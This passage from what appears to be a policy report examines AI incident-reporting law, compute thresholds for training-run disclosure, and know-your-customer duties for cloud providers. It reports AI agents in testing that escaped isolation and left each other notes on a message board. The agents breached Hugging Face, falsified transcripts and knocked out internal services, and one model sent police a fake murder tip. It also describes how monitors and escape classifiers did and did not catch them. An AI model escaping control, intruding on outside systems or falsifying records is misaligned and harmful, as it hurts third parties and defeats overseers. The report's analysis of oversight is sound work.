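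| EU: serious incident | Arguable | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | No | No |
| Federal: control incident | Yes | Probably | Arguable |

The incidents that least fit the legal definitions had the quickest political effect. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, the visa applications prompted the first "action" of the White House's new AI task force. The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, treat this as a mandate, but its legal force is doubtful. Only three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, had found no general US duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not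 yet caused concrete harm. Other laws cover parts of the problem. For example, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, but neither rule covers a visa form full of invented answers.

### Three clocks

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. They complained more about this delay than about the tip's effects. Hoefer points out that the episode involves three separate dates. The incident occurred on July 18, Anthropic discovered it in late September, and it notified the police on October 7.

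About ten weeks passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, and another one or two before it told the police. Statutory deadlines apply only to the second interval. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline and might have met California's 15-day one. The first interval can matter more, because a company that catches one stray visa application in May has until August to prevent the other nineteen.

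At Hugging Face the intervals were much shorter. OpenAI discovered its own role about nine days after the intrusion began, and notification followed in a day or less. But the date of discovery depends on which event OpenAI had to discover. It is July 20 for the break-in, but it could be as early as late May for the agents' escape from isolation, because an internal team saw evidence of that then. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, but the leaders of the response still didn't understand what the agents had been doing.

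If a statute's reporting deadline runs from when "the developer" discovers an incident, the statute needs to specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may know the facts without recognising their importance, while the people who would file the report don't know them. Illinois's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little because it depends on whether the facts were sufficient to support that belief, but someone still has to connect them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

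### What companies detect and what they record

A company can report only what it detects. OpenAI had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour while the model worked. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had already used knowledge of this attack to improve those monitors, so they might do less well against an unfamiliar one.

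After OpenAI's announcement, other developers searched their records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. One such review, by Anthropic, covered more than 141,000 items, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That review concerned cybersecurity testing, and Anthropic announced the results on July 30, twelve days after the false murder tip. The tip came from a different kind of test, and Anthropic didn't find it for another two months.

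Monitors also look for specific events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags a model when it tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action and alerts a person. This might stop another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it would probably have let the police tip through, because that test deliberately gave the model web access.

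When a reporting duty begins at discovery, a company that watches its models closely will find more incidents, file more reports and attract more attention from regulators. A company that barely looks can truthfully say it has nothing to report, and none of the state incident-reporting provisions requires developers to look for incidents.

Keeping records is as important as raising alarms. A company that deletes its test logs after a month can't check in September what a model did in July. The voluntary federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, and the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case show why they are needed. METR had good access, but it warned that its datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity and that it had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

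This monitoring differs from state monitoring because the companies watch their own software on their own systems, and the government sees only what they choose or are required to pass on. In the tests behind the Hugging Face attack and the police tip, the logs also mostly recorded what AI agents did while no employee or customer was typing instructions to them.

That changes when people work alongside the model. When an employee uses a coding agent, the log of the agent's work also records the employee's requests, mistakes and working hours. OpenAI was already monitoring most such use before the attack, though no law required it. It has since extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its more capable Astra-class models, OpenAI requires monitoring of every workload with tools. It doesn't specify whether this includes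 customers' sessions. If it does, the monitoring used to detect rogue agents also covers the agents' reasoning about customers' documents.

A duty to detect incidents is a bigger step towards surveillance than a duty to report them, even if it affects few people and the law bars the state from seeing the logs. If a company chooses to record people's activity, that is a matter between the company, its staff and its customers. If a statute requires it, the company is recording them because the state told it to, as telecommunications companies did under Europe's data retention laws.

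### Proposals for a wider trigger

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. It would exclude the visa applications and the murder tip, since the models used public forms and took nothing confidential. It would also exclude the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, because those systems did not belong to a third party.

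The request surprised people because OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who argues that smaller competitors may be unable to absorb costs that OpenAI can. OpenAI says its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research. OpenAI's motives may well be mixed, but the gap in the law still exists.

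GovAI's brief goes further and recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's definition already covers internal models, so including them would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable there. Dropping the injury condition would have mattered more. An explicit rule on internal models could make a real difference in the EU, where research and testing are largely exempt.

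The brief would also specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen credentials and other traces.

GovAI also recommends independent investigation of serious incidents. METR's investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI chose the dates it covered, excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was forthcoming, but it acknowledges that it considered whether a critical report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting. An investigator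 with a legal mandate would have less reason to worry about future invitations. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally using independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The purpose of California's law also supports a wider trigger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious, and says California will need to ensure that enough information about them reaches the government. The current trigger is doing badly by that standard, since the most informative AI incident of the year reached the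 public because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI chose to explain it.

Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, think the frontier developer is often the wrong party to ask for incident reports. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what it does. They cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, a case in which no frontier company would have had anything to report. Their memo to New York therefore recommends reporting along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. It also recommends criteria based on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because a training compute threshold is a poor guide to any of these.

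They are probably right about where future incidents will happen. But their proposal would change the duty more than GovAI's would, because a rule for a handful of developers could come to cover thousands of businesses that run agents, many of them with customers' data in their logs. Asking each business to detect incidents would mean much more recording.

### Volume, vagueness and over-reporting

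The main practical objection to reporting near misses is that there could be too many. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If every agent that joined the message board had counted as a separate near miss, one week of testing would have produced about 1,200 reports. Grouping them into one event avoids this, but the company must then decide which events belong together, and a single report can hide a worrying pattern.

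Vague wording makes this worse. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that "could" compromise confidential information, and the federal definition of a near miss depends on whether a control incident was reasonably foreseeable. A cautious company facing a penalty would report anything that might qualify, leaving a small state office to find the few reports that matter, while a less cautious company would use the same vagueness to report almost nothing. Matias and Zhang note that there are not yet any standards for AI incidents that would settle what to report.

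More reports would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. On June 27 OpenAI's responders had the alert, the logs and direct access to the agents' environment, and they let the test continue. An official with a one-paragraph summary is unlikely to have understood the danger better. However, the official might have received similar summaries from several companies. One agent leaving notes for another looks like a curiosity in a single report, but if three developers reported it, that would be a reason to warn the rest.

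A law could require a report whenever a model completes an unauthorised action on a system that belongs to someone outside the company, which is narrower than requiring one for every near miss. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the police tip, but exclude the much larger number of attempts that a safeguard blocks. No one would have to guess what might have happened next. It would miss warnings like the message board in May, at least until an agent reached an outside system, so a voluntary channel would have to cover those. The developer would also still have to notice the action, which took ten weeks in Philadelphia.

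## When a training run must be disclosed

A training run is a convenient trigger for a reporting duty because a developer can hardly overlook it, unlike an incident such as the false police tip, which Anthropic overlooked for ten weeks. The developer has to reserve thousands of chips and settle the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. If a law sets a threshold as a number of operations, the developer can work out before the run begins whether it will exceed it.

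### Counting the operations

One way to count starts from the design of the model. Developers cut training text into tokens, each a little shorter than a word on average. For each token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

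training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion) therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never achieve their peak speed for long. Suppose a developer has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and they run at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP after about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days.

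This run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its 19th day but stays under the American threshold of 10^26. The same chips would have to run for about six months to pass the American threshold.

The two methods require a company to reveal different information. Many developers treat the size of a model and the amount of its training data as trade secrets. The hardware count needs little more than the number of chips, their type and the dates, all of which could appear on an invoice. Even without knowing the utilisation, someone could calculate that these chips would reach at most 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 65 days at peak speed, so the run can't have crossed the American threshold.

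Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula must count only that fraction. A company whose model has 10^12 parameters, with a tenth of them active at a time, would overstate its compute tenfold if it entered the total. Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many attempts at a task and is trained to favor the kind that succeed. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, but developers may discard most of the attempts. California's definition includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run, but leaves unclear whether discarded attempts count.

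### Europe: a number and a chance to argue

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk, and carries the heavier duties, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models. Because they are hard to judge before a model exists, the Act presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

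According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that it will meet it. In the worked example, the developer knows it will cross the threshold as soon as it chooses 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, so the notice could be due before training starts. If the developer learned of the crossing only on the day it happened, the notice would be due two weeks later, about halfway through the run.

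The provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new evidence.

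The notification reveals little. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption and avoid the heavier duties has to disclose far more, because it must show what its model can and can't do, which probably means submitting test results. Rebuttal is voluntary, though a small company facing the cost of full compliance may feel it has little choice.

### The American duty that ended

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their current and planned training of the most powerful models, who held the weights, and how the companies protected those weights. Companies also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. For these requirements, Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important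 to national defence.

The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The cluster in the worked example would exceed the lower threshold in under five hours. The order also required anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

Commerce used this authority to collect initial responses to a mandatory survey of major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The department then proposed in September 2024 to make the reports routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required quarterly notifications from any American company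 that had carried out a training run over 10^26 operations or planned one within six months.

The same proposal covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The cluster in the example has a peak of 1.6 × 10^19, less than a sixth of that limit. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% of its peak, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The proposal therefore covered clusters that could cross the training threshold in about a month, whether or not their owners intended to.

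After a company notified the Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau would have sent it questions about its plans, security and test results. It could also have asked for other information about the safety and reliability of the models or about risks to national security. Almost any question about an advanced model would fit that description, so the proposal combined a precise trigger with wide discretion over what the bureau could collect.

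Covered companies would have had to file quarterly affirmations even when they had no activity to report, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. An authority could use these to tell whether a company had nothing to declare or had forgotten to file. They would also have made the duty continuous for covered companies, which brings it somewhat closer to supervision.

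President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the proposal. No federal duty to disclose training runs has replaced it. The voluntary federal practices on control incidents cover what models do, not how much compute went into them. Proposals in Congress would bring back a compute threshold. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would set it at 10^26, as California does, while a bill that Anthropic wrote would reportedly set it at 10^25.

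### California and New York don't ask for the number

The state laws use compute only to define who is covered. Under California's statute, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't have to tell the state that it has passed this threshold, or by how much. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. A state official who wanted a list of covered companies would have to compile it from public estimates or ask the companies.

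California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The public therefore learns something about test results but not the compute figure that made the tests reportable.

| Duty | Compute figure | Training plans | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 51 and 52 | Yes | Only that a run will cross the threshold | Only if the provider contests the presumption |
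| US order of 2023 and proposal of 2024 (no longer in effect) | Enough to show that a run exceeds 10^26 | Yes, up to six months ahead in the proposal | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Public summaries from large developers |

These kinds of disclosure differ in how much they expose. A compute figure is one fact about a run, and an authority can file it without doing anything more. A plan reveals what a company intends to build and when, which would be useful to its competitors. Plans also change, so a duty to disclose them produces repeated updates that give the authority a running picture of the company's research. Test results show what a model can do, including how it might help someone make a weapon. An official who receives them has to judge how good the tests were, and doing that properly may require access to the model.

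None of the three needs to include what users write. In this respect, compute disclosure is less intrusive than incident reporting, because a developer usually trains a model before any customer has used it. The training data may contain personal information, but no one can learn what the data contains from the number of operations.

### What a threshold keeps out

A compute threshold keeps a duty narrow mainly because large runs are expensive. On the cluster in the example, a 10^26 run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data. Commerce estimated in 2024 that its thresholds would affect no more than 15 companies. The rule would not have applied to a university laboratory or a hospital that adapts a small model.

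The threshold also limits official discretion, because two engineers with the same records should reach roughly the same count, whereas they might disagree for months about whether a model is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, called compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

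The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the particular compute thresholds have no strong technical basis. When Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The think tank cites projections from the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It worries that a rule meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred.

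### Capable models with little training compute

Capable models can also fall below the compute threshold, for several reasons. The simplest is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a model and releases its weights, and another company spends 10^23 to make it better at hacking. Nearly all of the modified model's ability comes from the original run. But California defines a frontier developer by how much compute that person has used or intends to use, so the second company doesn't qualify.

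California's vetoed 2024 bill was meant to address this. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. But a company can remove a model's safeguards for far less. A rule covering every cheap modification would have to apply to thousands of hobbyists and small firms.

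Distillation causes a bigger problem for the count. A developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, which then acquires much of the large model's ability. Training a small model with 4 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, well under both thresholds. But if a teacher model with 10^12 active parameters wrote all those tokens, generating them took another 2 × 10^25 operations. Including those operations puts the small model over the European threshold.

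Under the preamble to the EU's Act, generating synthetic data counts towards the total. California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. New York's original bill expressly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed this, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The same small model could therefore require notification in the EU but not be covered in New York.

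A model can also become more useful without further training if it does more computation when someone uses it, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem at length before answering. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and one that involves 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as many. None of these operations count as training compute. A law could also set a threshold for run-time compute, but someone would then have to measure how customers use the model, which is much closer to monitoring them.

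Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which affects every threshold, however carefully a law defines the count. Suppose the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. It would then no longer meet even the EU's threshold.

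The EU can change its threshold faster than California can. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and gives improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's law provides for an annual reassessment, but changing the definition takes a new statute. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust it by regulation. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that power among several changes made to address opposition. Fixing the number in statute protects companies from officials quietly extending the duty, but it also means the duty covers less of the frontier every year unless the legislature acts.

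### Most Claude models are under the American line

This forecast had come true by the end of 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

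*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports an Anthropic employee's clarification that the figure includes the stages after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning. So the company didn't get under the threshold by leaving those stages out. Kaplan's "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several of the Opus models fall below 10^26 and that the more powerful Fable models exceed it.

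Anthropic therefore probably remains a frontier developer in California, since a single model over the threshold is enough. But the reporting duty also depends on the model involved, because all four types of critical safety incident under SB 53 concern a frontier model, which the statute defines by the same 10^26 operations. If a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and killed someone, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it. Anthropic could also release that model without the transparency report that the law requires for a frontier model.

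A competitor that trained all of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer and would fall outside the law, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue and a model as capable as Anthropic's best. The $500 million revenue test would not bring it under the law, because that test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

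The EU's threshold holds up better because models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations still require notification there. But "under 10^26" could mean far under, and according to backslashN, Anthropic used considerably less in many cases. A few more years of similar progress could create the same problem in Europe.

Kaplan's remark about public estimates weakens one of the best arguments for compute thresholds, which is that compute can be counted objectively. Only someone with the company's records can do that count. An outsider who thought the leading Claude models were all above 10^26 would have been wrong about most of them, and California has no routine way to find out because it never receives the number. Epoch's projections of how many models will cross the threshold may also be too high if they rest on similar estimates.

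Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring most of these models back under the disclosure duty, but it would reach other companies too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the Anthropic bill for this reason, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He puts the proposed threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, imply that most Claude models were trained with less than ten times that threshold.

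Sacks is right that smaller firms could reach the lower threshold. At the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A start-up that can spend that much on one run can also send a short notice about it, but annual audits and a full safety framework would be a real burden. His objection is therefore much stronger against those requirements than against disclosing how much compute a run used.

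When training needs less compute, monitoring it also requires wider surveillance. backslashN points out that several proposals for international agreements assume that governments can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a third of the compute is enough, the run in the worked example can be done in 65 days with about 5,300 chips instead of 16,000. Many more buildings contain 5,300 chips, and a government that wanted to keep detecting equally capable models would have to collect information about all of them.

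### Other ways to draw the line

Revenue is the least intrusive alternative. Public companies already publish it, and tax authorities receive it from other companies. An earlier California Assembly analysis explains that the state's drafters added a $100 million revenue test to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million. But a revenue test would cover a profitable company with a harmless model and, like California's civil penalties, miss a rich laboratory that sells nothing.

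A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development among its possible triggers, alongside company valuation, capital raised, number of staff and training compute. To apply a spending test, a regulator has to examine a company's budget and decide which salaries and cloud bills count as AI research. This requires more information than a revenue test, but it still reveals nothing about users and little about the models.

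A bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would measure research in compute instead of dollars. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check the reports. The reports would cover the experiments that produce better algorithms, which a count of the final training run leaves out. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual models need less of it.

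However, someone would have to classify how the chips were used each month, and the verifier would need enough access to check the classification. The bill would also cap the compute that companies use to build more capable systems, so the reports would be used as evidence to enforce the cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and says it could seriously slow progress in capabilities. Companies have much more reason to dispute a monthly classification when it determines how much research they may do.

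Capability tests measure what legislators worry about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would treat a distilled model and its teacher alike if they could do the same things. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it qualifies, so many models that turn out to be harmless would have to be tested too. After each significant update, as well as at the start, a regulator would need either access to the models or enough detail about the developers' own tests to trust the results.

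Pretraining loss might be a middle option for triggering disclosure. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set themselves common limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve. Both were discussing how to pace development, but a disclosure law could use the same measure. This would partly correct for better algorithms, because a company that reached a low loss with little compute would still have to report it. Kaplan warns that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train models to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator would also need all companies to measure loss on the same text, and it might have to run the models itself to check.

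California may go further than any of these. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. This would cover a frontier model trained on 6 × 10^25 operations, because the developer could no longer avoid the rules by using less compute. It would also give outside testers access to unfinished work at companies that have never had an incident or trained a very large model.

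A less burdensome fix is to lower the compute threshold for a simple notice and keep heavier duties for models that tests show to be unusually capable. The developer in the worked example would report its compute figure, 3.6 × 10^25, and the state would ask for test results only if it had reason to believe the model was near the frontier. Most companies would send only the notice. This rule still wouldn't cover a small distilled model unless the law also counted the teacher model's compute, and it would rely on developers to declare every run and report its compute honestly.

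## When a company must report on its customers

An authority that doesn't want to rely on a developer's word could ask the company that rented out the chips to report a training run, since that company knows who paid for it. But a reporting duty comes much closer to surveillance when a company has to report on a customer rather than on itself. AI companies face a similar demand to report on people who use their chatbots, which became urgent in Canada after a mass shooting in February 2026.

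### Reporting without searching

American law on child sexual abuse material has the clearest rule for companies that learn of a customer's crime. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (U.S. Code, 2022), requires an online provider to file a report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that forwards it to the police. The section explicitly does not require a provider to monitor its users, read their communications or search for illegal material.

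A provider can be fined only if it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. Congress has raised the maximum fine for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US statutes.

The rule works fairly well partly because possessing the images is itself a crime, so a moderator who sees one doesn't have to guess what the user will do next. A provider must report an apparent offence, but it can choose whether to report signs that someone is planning one.

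The EU's rules go further by also covering crimes that are likely to happen. Article 8 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) forbids any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to seek out signs of illegal activity. Under Article 18, however, a company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities if it has information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety "has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place", as quoted in *Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from Germany's federal criminal police (BKA). The company must also provide all relevant information it has.

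A suspicion that someone will commit an offence is therefore enough to create a duty to report in Europe, while in the United States a provider that knows an offence is planned can still choose whether to report it. The phrase "all relevant information" is also open-ended when a company stores years of someone's messages. The European Commission was still working out how to apply the article nearly two years after it took full effect. Its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) covers a seven-week consultation that ended in January 2026 and was meant to help national regulators supervise compliance.

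Under both systems, a company must report what it knows but has no duty to search. This protects users as long as "knows" keeps its ordinary meaning. But, as with incident reports, a company can protect itself by remaining ignorant. Legislators who notice this may respond by punishing companies for what they *should* have known. Companies could then avoid liability only by searching, so a clause saying they don't have to search would do little to protect users.

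Companies also search when no law requires them to. Many large platforms compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and automatically report what they find. Whether the government's involvement can turn such a search into a government search is a constitutional question.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules that would have made American cloud companies identify their customers and report some of them. The rules covered *infrastructure as a service*, which means renting out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. BIS compared the rules to know-your-customer rules in other industries, which help companies spot risks such as fraud and terrorist financing.

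Each provider would first have needed a written programme for checking identities. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that the programme would have covered both prospective and current customers, and that providers would have had to confirm the customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The government wanted to know about foreign customers, but a provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them, so an American shop renting space for its website would have had to answer too.

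This part of the proposal had no compute threshold, so it would have covered far more people than the reporting of training runs. However, the provider would have kept most of the information itself and certified its programme to the government each year. Commerce could also have exempted a provider from some of the paperwork if it monitored its customers more closely, through an approved programme to deter abuse that included procedures for detecting warning signs in their accounts.

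Providers would then have had to report particular training runs. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes the duty as applying when a provider knows of a deal with a foreign person that leads, or might lead, to a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could help someone carry out malicious activity online. The provider would have had 15 days to report the deal. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information.

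The proposal listed what a report had to contain, and a provider would have found some items much easier to supply than others.

| Information | How the provider could get it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment | Account records |
| Internet addresses used to reach the account | Access logs |
| Type of AI chip | The provider's own equipment |
| Estimated number of operations | A maximum from the bill; the customer for a better figure |
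| Expected start and completion dates | The reservation, or the customer |
| How the customer protects the model | The customer |

None of these items requires the provider to read the customer's code or data, but deciding whether a report is due is harder. President Biden's executive order had set a provisional test that the provider could apply without inspecting the customer's work: more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above a certain size. The proposed definition instead depended on whether a model could help with activities such as finding software vulnerabilities or manipulating people into revealing passwords. If two customers rented identical chips for identical periods, one to train a model of protein structures and the other to train a model to hack at an expert level, the provider could not tell from their bills which was which.

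According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition could have captured all sufficiently large models, with the Secretary of Commerce publishing the technical parameters separately. If those parameters had included only a compute threshold, providers could have gone back to counting chip-hours. Until the parameters were published, as Wilson Sonsini pointed out, providers would have been responsible for deciding which customers might be training a covered model.

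The proposal's definition of knowledge increased the pressure on providers to investigate. It included awareness that something was highly probable, which the government could infer from wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth. That is a reasonable way to stop a provider from ignoring an obvious warning. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader standard, under which a possible violation is failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about. The provider could have faced civil or criminal penalties. A cautious provider would have wanted to see what its largest foreign customers were training, or made them explain it, even though the proposal did not require it to inspect their work.

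Commerce hadn't finalised the rules when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training-run reports. The identity checks had a separate basis in Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in the last days of his first term and didn't revoke. A government could therefore revive the checks, which affect more people, more easily than the reports, which provide more information about AI.

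### Using the bill as a threshold

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The scheme would cover only customers above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust as technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records on those customers and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argue that this offers finer control than restrictions on selling chips, because a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time, while a chip sold abroad is much harder to take back.

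The threshold is easy to apply to most customers. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The provider can calculate the most work they could possibly have done:

50,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

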